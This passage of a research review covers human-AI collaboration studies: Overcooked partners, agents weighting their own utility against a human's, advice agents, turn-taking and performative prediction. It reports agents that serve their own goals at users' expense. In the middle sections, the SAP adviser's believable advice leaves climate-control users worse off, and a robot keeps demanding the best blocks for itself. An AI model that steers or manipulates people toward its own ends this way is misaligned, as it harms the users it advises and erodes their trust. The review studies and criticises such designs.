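w₁ × (onions picked up) + w₂ × (tomatoes picked up) + w₃ × (soups delivered) + …

Each partner has a hidden reward with random weights, so one may favour tomatoes while another keeps putting dishes on the counter. Each learns in simulation to maximise its hidden reward alongside a companion that maximises the official score. The researchers discard partners that behave too much alike, add some that pursue the official score, and train the final agent with the resulting group.

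The agent averaged 278 points with a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pots, while agents trained by three other methods averaged 16 to 23. In the study with 60 volunteers, it was the only agent that added tomatoes to pots that already held some, which it did 1.41 times per game on average. It could still make onion soup, and it scored about as well as the others with people who preferred onions. In a kitchen with several kinds of order, it averaged 383 points with people, compared with 317 to 324 for the others.

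This is a lower level trained in simulation, as Azaria proposes, but with random goals instead of goals learned from people. Random goals are easy to generate, and they evidently covered the volunteers' preference for tomatoes. They may work less well outside a kitchen, where designers would first have to think of every event that people might care about.

### Keeping a partner's habits when the task changes

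If a goal and a way of pursuing it are separate, people should keep their habits when only part of a task changes. Shih, Sawhney and colleagues tested this with 23 pairs of people in separate rooms in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2021). Both members of a pair scored a point if they chose the same good option without talking. Some situations had two good options, so the pair had to settle on one over five tries.

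The pairs then moved to a new task. On their first try, they did much better in situations with the same two good options as before than in situations with two different ones. They had apparently carried over their convention, but only to situations where it still applied.

Shih and colleagues built an agent with one module for the task and another for each partner. For each action, the agent multiplies the task module's probability by the current partner module's probability, then rescales the products to add up to 1. Suppose options 2 and 4 are both good, so the task module gives each 50%. If the partner module gives 80% to option 2 and 10% to option 4, the agent chooses option 2 with a probability of 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. If only option 4 is good, the task module gives it 100%, and the partner's habits make no difference.

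To keep the modules' roles separate, training pushes the task module towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. The agent generally adapted to new partners faster than agents without this training, including in a small version of Hanabi. None of the partners were live people, though some were simulations based on the pairs' choices. The experiment with pairs therefore supports the assumption behind the agent more than the agent itself.

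### Two levels inside the agent

*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (Aroca-Ouellette et al., 2025) puts the two levels in the agent instead of in a model of its partner. Its Overcooked agent has a manager that picks the next subtask, such as fetching an onion or serving a soup, and a worker that makes the moves. The worker earns its main reward for completing the subtask, whatever the teammate does. This should stop the worker from learning odd habits, such as waiting to drop an onion until its teammate stands in a particular spot.

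The researchers ran two comparisons, one with 47 people and the other with 24, between two-level agents and ordinary agents that had trained with the same kinds of partner. In both, the two-level agents scored at least 18% higher with people overall, and people found them easier to understand. People preferred the two-level agent in 58% of choices in the first comparison and 65% in the second.

The difference was much larger when the researchers swapped two tiles in each kitchen and had agents play with copies of themselves. The ordinary agents averaged about 10 points, and the two-level agents averaged 112 and 127. After a pot has moved, an agent can still use the knowledge that onions belong in it, but not a memorised route to it.

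Part of this advantage may come from the designers' knowledge of the game. They wrote the list of subtasks and gave the worker small extra rewards for efficient choices, such as using a counter that saved steps. The study also doesn't test whether modelling a person on two levels works, because the agent has no explicit model of what its teammate wants. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues suggest adding one in future work.

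### What happens when the person adapts

None of these systems tests Azaria's full proposal. After learning from human data, his human model would keep training with the agent, either simultaneously or in alternating rounds, until the two reach an equilibrium. Only the lower level would change during this stage. A simulated pedestrian who wants to cross quickly and safely would learn that the car always stops, and would start crossing highways. Designers could then see the problem before real pedestrians did the same.

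Yu and colleagues come closest, because each of their simulated partners learns alongside a companion. But the partners no longer learn once the final agent's training begins, so they can't discover its weaknesses. Laidlaw and colleagues also train their assistant with a fixed human model. The woman in Çelikok and colleagues' car responds to each proposal, but the rule she follows never changes. She expects the car to agree with her from the next step onwards, however often it has disagreed before.

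Retraining the lower level could also make it less like a person. Laidlaw and colleagues' models that learned only in simulation were the worst at predicting people, and a simulated pedestrian who practises for millions of rounds may find tricks that no real pedestrian would. A possible remedy, based on their combined model, is to let the simulated person look for better actions while keeping her close to recorded behaviour, but if she stays too close, she won't adapt at all.

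The equilibrium itself may be the wrong one. On the single-track road, the simulated driver and the agent could settle on the driver going first, while real drivers with the same goals settle on giving way.

An agent can also give people goals they didn't have before. Nobody could have recorded children's wish to stop cars for fun before there were cars that stopped for everyone. Retraining the lower level would only show how children pursue goals already in the model, so designers would have to ask people about their goals again once the cars were on the road.

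## Does an agent gain by serving the human's goals as well as its own?

An agent that knows what its partner wants can include her goals in its own objective. It then maximises

βu(A) + (1 − β)u(H)

where u(A) is the agent's utility, u(H) is the human's, and β is the weight that the agent puts on itself. An agent with a β of 1 is completely selfish. At 0.5 it counts both parties equally, and at 0 it considers only the human.

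Azaria proposes this design even for agents that ultimately care only about their own score, because he expects it to raise that score. Suppose an agent has two plans. Its model of the person predicts that a greedy plan will earn the agent 10 points and the person 2, and that a fair plan will earn them 8 each. But the model omits another action the person can take under the greedy plan, which earns her 4 points and the agent nothing. An agent that counts only its own points chooses the greedy plan, expects 10 points and gets none. An agent with a β of 0.5 values the greedy plan at 6 and the fair plan at 8, so it chooses the fair plan and gets 8 points. Any β below 0.75 leads to the same choice.

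The weighted agent does better than the selfish one, with no more information about the person, because people tend to deviate from a model's predictions in ways that benefit them. A plan that already benefits her gives her less reason to deviate. But if the fair plan also left her an option worth 12 points to her and nothing to the agent, the weighted agent wouldn't anticipate her taking it.

People also return favours and take revenge. Shapira and Azaria expect them to cooperate less with a selfish agent, even when doing so leaves them worse off. In the example, the person might give up her own 2 points just to stop the agent from getting 10. She can only do this if she notices how the agent is treating her.

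### How much weight should the agent put on itself?

Shapira and Azaria derive β from an equation for v, the total score the agent can expect. H is the most it could earn if it planned perfectly for people's behaviour, and L is some low score. The accuracy μ (mu) is the share of individual actions that the human model predicts correctly. The correlation ρ (rho) measures how closely the two players' scores rise and fall together. It is 1 if they always do, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one always falls as the other rises.

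They start with

v = β(μH + (1 − μ)L) + (1 − β)(L + ρ(H − L))

The agent benefits from effort on its own score in proportion to the model's accuracy, μ. Effort on the human's score always succeeds because she helps, and it benefits the agent in proportion to ρ. This equation is linear in β, so the best weight is 1 if μ is larger than ρ and 0 if it is smaller.

But the model won't stay accurate once an agent exploits it. Shapira and Azaria's second equation therefore replaces μ with (1 − β)μ, so that a completely selfish agent's model has no accuracy left. They consider this too pessimistic, and their final equation uses (1 − β/2)μ, which falls only by half:

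v = β((1 − β/2)μH + (1 − (1 − β/2)μ)L) + (1 − β)(L + ρ(H − L))

Subtracting L and dividing by H − L gives the share of the possible gain that the agent gets:

(v − L)/(H − L) = βμ(1 − β/2) + (1 − β)ρ

The slope of this expression is μ(1 − β) − ρ. It falls as β rises, so the agent does best where the slope is zero:

β = 1 − ρ/μ

If the model is right 80% of the time and the correlation is 0.4, for example, the agent should give itself half the weight.

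Applying the same steps to the second equation gives a slope of μ(1 − 2β) − ρ and a best weight of (1 − ρ/μ)/2. With a perfect model (μ = 1), the best weight becomes (1 − ρ)/2, an earlier formula for β.

If complete selfishness reduces the model's accuracy by a fraction k, the best weight is (1 − ρ/μ)/(2k). Shapira and Azaria had no measurements of k, so they guessed 1 and then a half, which is why the two results differ by a factor of two.

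### Where the formula fails

Some inputs give weights outside the allowed range of 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.9 and μ is 0.8, β is about −0.13, and the agent would try to lower its own score. If ρ is −0.4 and μ is 0.8, β is 1.5, and the agent would give up points to hurt the human. Because the predicted score has a single peak, the best allowed weight is then the nearer end of the range.

A weight of 0 can be disastrous, though. Shapira and Azaria examined an agent with a β of 0 in the single-track road game. It moves to the lower row to let the human pass and stays there. When she reaches her goal, the agent is directly beneath her and can't get back onto the road, so it loses a point every turn forever. Even a tiny weight on its own score should give it a reason to step aside somewhere it could get out again.

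The formula doesn't predict this failure. In the road game β was 0.13, which would result from a μ of 0.8 and a ρ of about 0.7. With those values, the formula predicts that the agent will get 71% of the possible gain at a β of 0.13 and 70% at a β of 0. The error comes from assuming that the agent benefits from the human's success in proportion to ρ. The players' scores in this game are correlated largely because both lose 100 points in a crash, so the correlation is a poor guide to how an agent will do if it always gets out of the way.

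The formula also compares two numbers that measure different things. A μ of 0.8 is impressive if people choose among five actions, but less so if they choose between two. Small errors add up. If a model predicts each move with 85% accuracy and its errors are independent, it predicts ten in a row correctly only about 20% of the time.

The units of utility also matter. Multiplying the human's utility by 10 makes the agent care ten times as much about her but leaves ρ and μ unchanged, so the formula gives the same β. In Shapira and Azaria's games, both players earn the same kind of points, but someone designing a car would have to decide how many seconds of a pedestrian's time are worth one second of a passenger's.

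The formula is best treated as a first guess. In the road game, the agent that used it did far better than the selfish and equal-weight agents, but Shapira and Azaria didn't test nearby weights, such as 0.05 or 0.3, which might have done even better.

### The cleaning game

Shapira and Azaria's cleaning game gives people more opportunity to respond to how the agent treats them. A player loses 5 points for moving and only 1 for staying put, so each would rather the other did the work. The researchers had 412 people play once each, on one of three maps.

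| Agent | What it does | Agent's score | Human's score | Times the human stayed put |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route planner | Cleans along the shortest route | 0.83 | 0.86 | 2.6 |
| Nearest | Goes to the nearest dirt | 0.69 | 0.78 | 3.1 |
| Farthest | Goes to the farthest dirt it can reach before the human | 0.50 | 0.53 | 2.3 |
| Idle | Never moves | 1.11 | 0.11 | 9.1 |
| Random | Moves at random | 0.24 | 0.26 | 4.9 |
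| Selfish learner | Maximises its own score against a human model | 1.10 | 0.11 | 8.8 |
| Socially aware learner | Maximises the weighted sum | 1.19 | 0.64 | 1.21 |

The scores seem to be in hundreds of points, since an idle agent that starts with 50 points and gets the 100-point bonus would finish with 111 after 39 turns. The socially aware agent scored significantly higher than every other agent (p < 0.01), but it beat the idle one by only about 8 points. People punished the idle agent by staying put, but selfishness still worked quite well in this game because the agent lost only 1 point each time and people cleaned the room in the end.

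People earned 86 points with the route planner but 64 with the socially aware agent, perhaps because they did more of the work with the socially aware agent. Assuming every game ended with a clean room, the writer of this report estimates that the socially aware agent made only about three moves per game while its partner made about 17. The route planner and its partner made an estimated 12 or 13 each. A little help was apparently enough to keep people working, but when an agent helped a lot, some people may have sat back and let it finish.

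People still recognized that the socially aware agent was selfish. They rated its selfishness at 5.37 out of 7, closer to the selfish learner's 6.13 than to the route planner's 3.07.

The formula gave β values of 0.419, 0.74 and 0.615 on the three maps. People were happiest with the agent on the map with the lowest β and least happy on the map with the highest, as one would expect. But the maps differed in other ways too, and if the researchers divided people equally, only about 20 played with each agent on each map.

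### An agent that gives advice

A designer can also choose the weight by simulation. *Strategic Advice Provision in Repeated Human-Agent Interactions*, by Azaria, Gal and colleagues, describes an agent called SAP that recommends one of four roads to a commuter each day. The commuter wants a short trip, while the agent's goal is to keep her fuel use low. The agent has information about the day's traffic, but she knows only how her own earlier trips went. She can ignore the advice.

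The researchers modelled her as choosing among five options, the four roads and "follow the advice". She judges each option by its past cost:

AC(t) = Σ HC(t′)/(δ(t − t′))

HC(t′) is the option's cost to her on an earlier day t′, or a default value if she didn't choose it that day, and δ (delta) is a constant fitted to data. The sum covers all earlier days. The formula applies hyperbolic discounting to memories instead of future rewards. Yesterday's trip counts twice as much as one from two days ago and ten times as much as one from ten days ago.

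A quantal response formula turns these costs into probabilities. Each option gets a weight of exp(−λAC), and the weight on following advice is added to the advised road's own weight. Suppose there are four roads, each with a weight of 1, and following the advice has a weight of 2. She takes the advised road with a probability of 3/6, or 50%. If a bad recommendation cuts the weight on advice to 0.5, the probability falls to 1.5/4.5, or 33%. The model thus includes one kind of reaction to the agent, a loss of trust after bad advice.

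Azaria and colleagues fitted several models to 2,250 choices by 90 people. The hyperbolic model fitted best, slightly ahead of one in which older trips fade at a constant rate, and further ahead of one in which people remember only the last seven trips.

SAP recommends the road with the lowest weighted cost:

(1 − w) × travel time + w × fuel

Here w serves as β, and each cost is divided by its average so that minutes and litres are comparable. To find the best w, the researchers tried every value from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, simulating 10,000 commuters for each value and recording the total fuel used. Fuel use was lowest at a w of 0.58.

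On one day, one road would have taken 43 minutes and 3 litres of fuel, and another 18 minutes and 4.19 litres. Scaled by the four roads' averages of 68 minutes and 5.6 litres, their weighted totals are about 0.58 and 0.55. SAP recommended the faster road because its total was lower, and the driver took it. The next day SAP recommended a road that took 31 minutes and only 1.6 litres, and she took that too. SAP applies the same weight every day and doesn't keep track of favours, though the two recommendations look like an exchange of them.

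The researchers then tested the agents with people, who knew that the adviser's goal differed from theirs.

| Adviser | Weight on fuel | Fuel (litres) | Travel time (minutes) | Advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6.20 | 64.0 | – |
| Recommends the fastest road | 0 | 6.44 | 56.6 | 63.6% |
| SAP with a simpler human model | 0.29 | 5.76 | 56.6 | 70.8% |
| SAP with the hyperbolic model | 0.58 | 5.08 | 64.8 | 52.6% |
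| Planner that simulates future days | – | 5.35 | 67.1 | 52.2% |
| Recommends the road with the lowest fuel use | 1 | 5.88 | 64.3 | 31.0% |

Completely selfish advice worked badly. People followed it 31% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had chosen among the four roads at random. People used the least fuel when advised by SAP with the hyperbolic model (p < 0.05), 18% less than with no advice. In this experiment, an agent gained by giving weight to the human's goals.

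People followed advice from the version of SAP with a weight of 0.29 more often than advice that was always best for them. Azaria and colleagues suggest that the best advice seemed too good to be true, though the difference could also be due to chance.

They repeated the test with a car's climate control, and 272 people each played 25 rounds. The person chose a power level from 1 to 10 and scored twice her comfort minus the energy used. The agent's only goal was to save energy. It recommended a level, which she could follow partway, for example by choosing 4 when it recommended 3. SAP lowered the average level to 3.95 (p < 0.001 against every other method). The average was 5.20 without advice, 4.44 with an adviser that always recommended level 1, and 4.36 with one that planned ahead using a simplified model of the human.

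The planner did worse than SAP, even though SAP only compares weighted costs. Azaria and colleagues attribute this partly to the planner's heavy reliance on an imperfect model of the human. SAP uses its model only to choose the weight, so it has fewer chances to pick actions whose value the model overestimates.

### When does influence stop being collaboration?

With the weight set at 0.58, the best value for the agent, SAP's commuters took 64.8 minutes per trip, slightly longer than with no advice. With a weight of 0.29, they would have saved over seven minutes per trip, and the agent would still have used less fuel than without advice.

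In the climate control game, people scored lower on average with SAP's advice (11.02 points) than with no advice (12.29). They also scored slightly lower than people whose adviser always recommended the lowest level (11.26). That adviser was so obviously selfish that people mostly ignored it. SAP's advice was more believable, so it led people further from the choices that were good for them.

One reasonable test of collaboration is whether the person does at least as well as she would have without the agent. By that standard, the version of SAP with a weight of 0.29 collaborated with its drivers, and the climate control version didn't collaborate with its users. Another test is whether the advice would still work if she knew how the agent chose it. Commuters knew that the agent had a different goal, but they couldn't see how long the other roads would have taken, so they were unlikely to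 notice advice that served only the agent.

An agent may have good reasons to put other things ahead of its user. Azaria and colleagues mention a medical system that recommends an older antibiotic instead of a highly effective new one, to slow the spread of drug resistance. A patient might accept that if the doctor explained it. They also mention navigation apps that may send drivers past certain places to collect data, which is harder to defend.

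Azaria and colleagues say they deliberately chose a confrontational setting, and that designers who care about users' satisfaction can add it to the agent's own goals. They expect the best weighting to favour the user more when the agent will work with her for longer. They also warn that people may feel manipulated if the weights change with how often they accept advice.

Shapira and Azaria's formula has a similar problem, because the agent gives itself more weight, and so does less for people, as its human model becomes more accurate. If ρ is 0.5, the agent's weight on itself is 0.17 when the model is right 60% of the time and 0.44 when it is right 90% of the time. A designer who wants people to benefit should therefore give their welfare a weight that doesn't depend on its usefulness to the agent.

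### When people can walk away

People have some protection from a selfish agent if they can stop dealing with it. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) tested which agents people would choose to keep. They used a game called Coins, in which two players collect coins of two colours. In the basic version, a player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but if it is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Each player gains by taking every coin, but their combined score is highest if each takes only their own colour.

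The researchers trained selfish agents and prosocial ones, which also took the other player's reward into account. They made some agents of each type clumsy by replacing half of their moves with random ones. Across three studies, 501 people rated the agents' warmth (for example, how well-intentioned they seemed) and competence.

People preferred the prosocial agents. Their ratings of an agent's warmth predicted their preferences better than the points they had earned with it. In the last study, 301 people played a round with one agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Each extra point in the warmth rating roughly doubled the odds that they would stay with the agent. How competent the agent seemed made no clear difference.

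In the first two studies, people tended to prefer agents that seemed less competent. They liked the clumsy selfish agent better than the skilled selfish one, perhaps because it was worse at taking their coins.

Participants' comments suggest why people might reward or punish an agent. One felt "anger and hatred" towards a selfish agent. Another felt bad about how nice a prosocial agent had been and "tried not to take many points from them". McKee and colleagues note that this guilt conflicts with Karpus and colleagues' finding that people readily exploit benevolent AI. Both can be true, since people may feel guilty and still take some of the points. The study shows that kindness helps an agent keep its partners, but it doesn't show whether the agent gains more from the extra rounds than it gives up by being kind.

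An agent can also treat the human's interests as a limit on its choices instead of adding them to its own. *Multiagent Learning During On-Going Human-Machine Interactions* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2004) describes an early agent of this kind. At each step it discards actions with a negative social value and takes whichever of the rest is best for itself. In a tiny study, six people played a maze version of the prisoner's dilemma with this agent and with one that simply made the best response to their past behaviour. All six ended up cooperating with the socially limited agent, after an average of 84 rounds. With the best-response agent, two people never reached cooperation, and play took an average of 206 rounds to settle. One person said of that agent, "I'd cooperate with him if he would just cooperate with me". Both players also earned more on average while learning with the socially limited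 agent.

### Taking turns

Sometimes no fixed weight gives a fair result. In the game Battle of the Sexes, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. Suppose an agent and a person each choose between X and Y. If both choose X, the agent gets 3 points and the person gets 1. If both choose Y, the scores are reversed. If they choose differently, neither gets any points.

An agent that maximises the weighted sum values meeting at X at 3β + (1 − β), or 1 + 2β, and meeting at Y at β + 3(1 − β), or 3 − 2β. It prefers X when β is above 0.5 and Y when β is below 0.5, so a small change in the weight around 0.5 moves it from always getting its way to always giving in. At exactly 0.5 it is indifferent, so the person can't predict what it will do.

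Azaria's fourth design, alternating utility, has the agent pursue its own utility for a share τ of the time and the human's for the rest. If the person goes along with it, the agent averages 1 + 2τ points and the person averages 3 − 2τ. When τ is 0.5, both average 2. If they played the equilibrium in which each chooses at random, they would fail to meet 62.5% of the time and average only 0.75 each.

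The person has to know which phase the agent is in. If she misreads it one time in five, both players' averages drop from 2 to 1.6. Azaria therefore recommends the design for agents that can announce their phase, perhaps with a gesture. He also suggests always giving some weight to both parties' interests, so that a generous agent doesn't accept a huge loss for a trivial benefit to the human. His formula requires a low β in the generous phase and a high β in the selfish phase, although his text says the reverse.

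In Battle of the Sexes, a person who knows whose turn it is has no reason to cheat, because going along always earns her more than choosing differently. In many other situations, a person can gain by cheating. If two people share a car, for example, the one who has it today gains by keeping it tomorrow. An agent that takes turns in such a situation depends on people to return its favours.

### Does a good deed excuse a selfish one?

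Azaria compares alternating utility to moral licensing, the idea that someone who has just done a good deed is more likely to do a bad one. Evidence for this is mixed. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated a well-known 2001 experiment online with 932 people. Some participants first had the chance to choose an outstanding job applicant who was a woman or Black. In theory, this should have made them more comfortable expressing a preference for men or white people in a later hiring question. The effect was close to zero for ethnicity and went in the opposite direction for gender.

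Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, combined 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. After correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, they found an effect of about half a standard deviation when other people could see what participants did and zero when nobody was watching. They think this suggests that licensing depends on having built a good reputation with others, and they consider the evidence inconclusive on whether feeling good about oneself also plays a part. The importance of an audience could explain why Xiao and colleagues found no consistent effect online. But this finding comes from comparing different studies, and the ones with observers may have differed in other ways.

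Even a strong licensing effect would give little support to Azaria's design, because the effect concerns how people behave after their own good deeds. An alternating agent needs people to accept its selfish turn after its generous one. Rotella and colleagues cite more relevant research, in which observers judged people with good reputations less harshly. The design depends mainly on reciprocity, which researchers can test directly by having people take turns with a machine.

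### Do people take turns with machines?

In the 2014 study *Learning in Repeated Games*, 58 people played repeated general-sum games with each other and with algorithms, and one algorithm did better overall than the people did. But an agent can earn a high score without cooperating much.

Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2018) studied cooperation itself in *Cooperating with machines*, starting with S++, the algorithm that had done best among 25 playing each other. S++ chooses among strategies that include taking turns, bullying, and punishing a partner who breaks a deal. It starts by aiming for a high score and lowers its aim if it keeps falling short. When S++ played with people, they reached the cooperative outcome in fewer than 30% of rounds, and people playing each other did not reliably do better.

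The researchers then let players send messages from a fixed list before each round. The new version, S#, announces what it plans to do and takes its partner's proposals into account. In the final study, 66 people played Chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the Alternator Game, where players do best by taking turns. They didn't know whether their partner was a person or a program. Messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both when people played each other and when they played S#.

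Two copies of S# cooperated even more, because they kept their promises. Many people abandoned a cooperative arrangement that was working, which nearly always lowered their own earnings, and a sizable number broke promises. Crandall and colleagues estimate that pairs of people would have done almost as well as pairs of S# if they had been equally loyal and honest.

A later experiment, in *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (Whiting, Gautam and colleagues, 2020), tested turn-taking with a physical robot. Two players take turns picking from nine blocks until each has three. A set scores well if its blocks match in colour or shape, or have nothing in common. The set of squares is the most valuable, and the best fair arrangement is for one player to get the squares and the other the triangles, then swap in the next round. Players can also settle for a safer arrangement in which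 both get a middling set every round.

Ten pairs of people played without communicating. None swapped squares and triangles, and most settled on the safer arrangement. When the researchers let ten other pairs talk, many took turns, and average earnings rose from $0.67 to $1.08 per round.

The robot, which used S#, had more trouble. When it gave no signals, it and its partner cooperated in about 25% of rounds, and only three of 12 people took turns with it for two rounds in a row. When it announced its strategy, people earned $0.76 per round instead of $0.46, and the robot earned $1.04 instead of $0.76. Facial expressions and remarks about its feelings also increased cooperation, even when it said nothing about its strategy.

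Prejudice against robots wasn't the main cause of these failures. In another test, ten people played silently against a person who was secretly following the algorithm's instructions, and the results looked much the same. The algorithm aimed for the highest-paying arrangements from the start, while people who couldn't talk preferred the safer one.

This supports Azaria's view that an alternating agent should announce which phase it is in. But he expects people to cooperate when the agent's turn comes, and not everyone did. Two people who played with the silent robot proposed taking turns and then refused to let it have the squares. In one pair of people who could talk, the first player kept the squares round after round until the second threatened to retaliate and then did. After that, they took turns for the rest of the game.

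The robot made unfair demands too. In 12 of the 22 games in which it announced its strategy, it proposed at least once that it should always get the squares, while only four of the 22 people made the same demand. Across all the conditions, it earned $0.90 per round, compared with $0.61 for its partners. Whiting and colleagues conclude that machines need to consider fairness and risk as well as earnings. An agent built to alternate on a fixed schedule wouldn't demand every turn, but unlike S#, which can punish a partner who breaks a deal, it would have no way to respond to a person who kept the squares.

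## How can an agent plan for people who adapt to it?

The people who kept the squares had worked out what the robot would put up with. Designers can find out about changes like this if they go on recording people after an agent comes into use. Azaria's fifth design, iterative modelling, does so in a loop:

1. Fit a human model to recorded behaviour.
2. Compute the agent's best response to that model.
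3. Let people interact with the new agent and record what they do.
4. Update the model and go back to step 2.

Azaria describes two ways to update the model. Designers can run the agent with a new group of people and fit the model to the new data, or they can use a model that takes the agent's behaviour as an input, so it can predict different reactions to different agents.

### Why the loop may never settle

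In the earlier yielding example, the safe action earns 5 points, and the bold action is better only if more than 75% of people yield. Suppose 90% of people yield when the agent has been playing safe, but only 60% do once they are used to a bold agent. Designers who refit the model to the latest data get this sequence:

| Round | Predicted yielding | Agent's choice | Points expected | Actual yielding | Points earned |
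|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Bold | 8 | 60% | 2 |
| 2 | 60% | Safe | 5 | 90% | 5 |
| 3 | 90% | Bold | 8 | 60% | 2 |
| 4 | 60% | Safe | 5 | 90% | 5 |

Each model correctly describes how people treated the previous agent but wrongly predicts how they will treat the next one. The agent averages 3.5 points, less than the 5 it would earn by playing safe and never learning. Recording more people in each round wouldn't help.

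An agent whose model takes the agent's own behaviour as an input would settle on the safe action after two rounds. By then it would have data on both agents, so it would predict 60% yielding for a bold agent and calculate that boldness is worth 2 points.

### When refitting converges

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when a loop like this settles. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge her a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

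Let θ (theta) stand for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce when the model is in use. Refitting then follows the rule

θₜ₊₁ = argmin_θ E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here ℓ(z; θ) is the model's loss, or prediction error, on a data point z. Each new model best fits the data produced under the previous one. A model is performatively stable if refitting returns the same model.

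Perdomo and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

The sensitivity ε (epsilon) limits how far people's behaviour can shift for a given change in the model. γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the loss's slope can change. Each refit multiplies the distance between two models by at most εβ/γ, so the models get closer together if εβ/γ is below 1. For squared error, γ and β are equal, so ε only needs to be below 1.

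Suppose an agent becomes gradually bolder as its predicted yielding rate rises, and the actual rate is 100% minus half the prediction. If the agent first predicts 90% and then uses each actual rate as its next prediction, its next predictions are 55%, 72.5% and 63.75%, and they approach 66.7%. Each error is half the size of the one before because the actual rate changes by half a point for every point of change in the prediction, a sensitivity of 0.5. With a sensitivity above 1, the errors would grow.

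The loop in the table can't converge, because the agent's behavior changes abruptly when its prediction crosses 75%. If it predicts that more than 75% of people will yield, it is bold, and 60% yield. If it predicts that fewer will, it is safe, and 90% yield. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example, in which the model alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that abrupt changes like this are common. For example, schools often give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff.

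Farina and Perdomo avoid the problem by letting the designer choose at random among several successive models. They use learning methods with vanishing regret, meaning that over time the models do almost as well on average as the best single model would have on the same data. They prove that a random choice among these models is close to stable, however people respond. For squared error, one such method is to fit each model to all the data so far instead of only the latest round.

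In the yielding example, the prediction would then settle near 75%. But the agent would still be bold when the prediction was slightly above 75% and safe when it was slightly below, so it would average about 3.5 points, as before. A stable prediction fits the data at least as well as any other single prediction, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent does well.

Perdomo and colleagues make a similar distinction between stable models and optimal ones. Suppose the agent can be bold in a share b of its encounters, and yielding falls steadily from 90% when b is 0 to 60% when b is 1. Its average score is then

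b(8 − 6b) + 5(1 − b) = 5 + 3b − 6b²

The agent does best by being bold 25% of the time, which earns about 5.4 points. But 82.5% of people yield to an agent that does this, so a designer who refits the model would conclude that the agent should be bold all the time. The only stable share is 50%, at which exactly 75% of people yield and the agent earns 5 points. To find the better policy, the designer has to predict how people would respond to agents they haven't met yet.

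The original framework also assumes that people respond to a given model in the same way every time they encounter it, but drivers may remember a car that drove boldly last month. A survey, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes extensions in which people's responses develop over time or depend on how much they trust the predictions. Another survey, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), notes that the framework makes assumptions about how smoothly people respond instead of modelling their utility functions. This lets it apply widely, but it leaves out the reasons for people's reactions, which Azaria wanted agents to consider.

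### A person who may come round

An agent can also plan with a model that includes how the person adapts to it. In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues studied a person and a robot carrying a table out of a room. They can turn the table either way, but one way is better because it leaves the robot facing the door. The person doesn't know this and may prefer the other way.

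In their bounded-memory model, the person remembers only the last few steps. If she and the robot have been turning the table in different directions, she switches to the robot's direction with probability α (alpha) and otherwise keeps her own. The robot doesn't know her α, called her adaptability, so it starts with five possible values and updates its belief after each disagreement. The table below leaves out the small chance that she acts at random.

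| α | Belief at the start | After one refusal | After two refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 40% | 53% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 10% | 3% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Suppose the better direction is worth 4 extra points and each attempt to insist costs 1 point. The average α is 0.5 at the start, so insisting gains 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 point on average. After one refusal the average is 0.25, and insisting only just pays for itself. After two it is about 0.17, and the robot should give in. (The real planner looks more than one step ahead.)

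The researchers tested this with 69 people in a simulation of the task. They encouraged people to prefer the worse direction by starting the table slightly turned that way. Participants were more likely to switch to the better direction with this robot than with one that had learned their preference by swapping roles with them (p = 0.036). Participants also found it more trustworthy than a robot that always insisted (p = 0.048).

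*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) reports that in two other settings, social navigation and shared control of a robot, robots that planned this way also outperformed robots that only adapted to people, and people rated their trust in both similarly. People can adapt by learning facts as well as by giving way. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a robot could reveal its limits by trying to lift a bottle that was too heavy, and most people worked out that they should empty the bottle first. Teams did better when the robot allowed for the chance that a person wouldn't learn this than when it assumed everyone would.

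In the bounded-memory model, though, the person only joins the robot or doesn't, and never thinks about how it will react to her. If she knew that it gave in after two refusals, she could get her way every time by refusing twice. This would do little harm when both want the table out of the room, but on a road it would be like the behaviour of the drivers who forced the cautious car off the bridge.

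### Two learners with a private code

Designers could instead let a simulated person and an agent learn together, so that each adapts to the other, but they may adapt too closely. Suppose one learner happens to step left before fetching a tomato, and the other happens to fetch a carrot when it sees this. If the dish succeeds, the reward strengthens both habits, and after many repetitions the step left becomes a signal that no stranger would understand. The Hanabi programs that used "red" or "yellow" to point to the newest card had developed such a code.

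Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, tested how well agents that had learned together worked with unfamiliar partners. In their version of Overcooked, two players make one of three salads. Each salad needs one ingredient from each side of a divided kitchen, so the players must choose the same salad, and they can't talk. The agents succeeded in 100% of games with their training partners but only 18.75% with agents from other training runs. They often failed even when both had learned to make the same salad, so different recipe choices can't be the whole explanation.

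### No agent can learn to work with everyone

An agent might avoid private codes by learning about each new partner as it goes. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that this can't work with every possible partner. They begin with a game that has these payoffs for the agent:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
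|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

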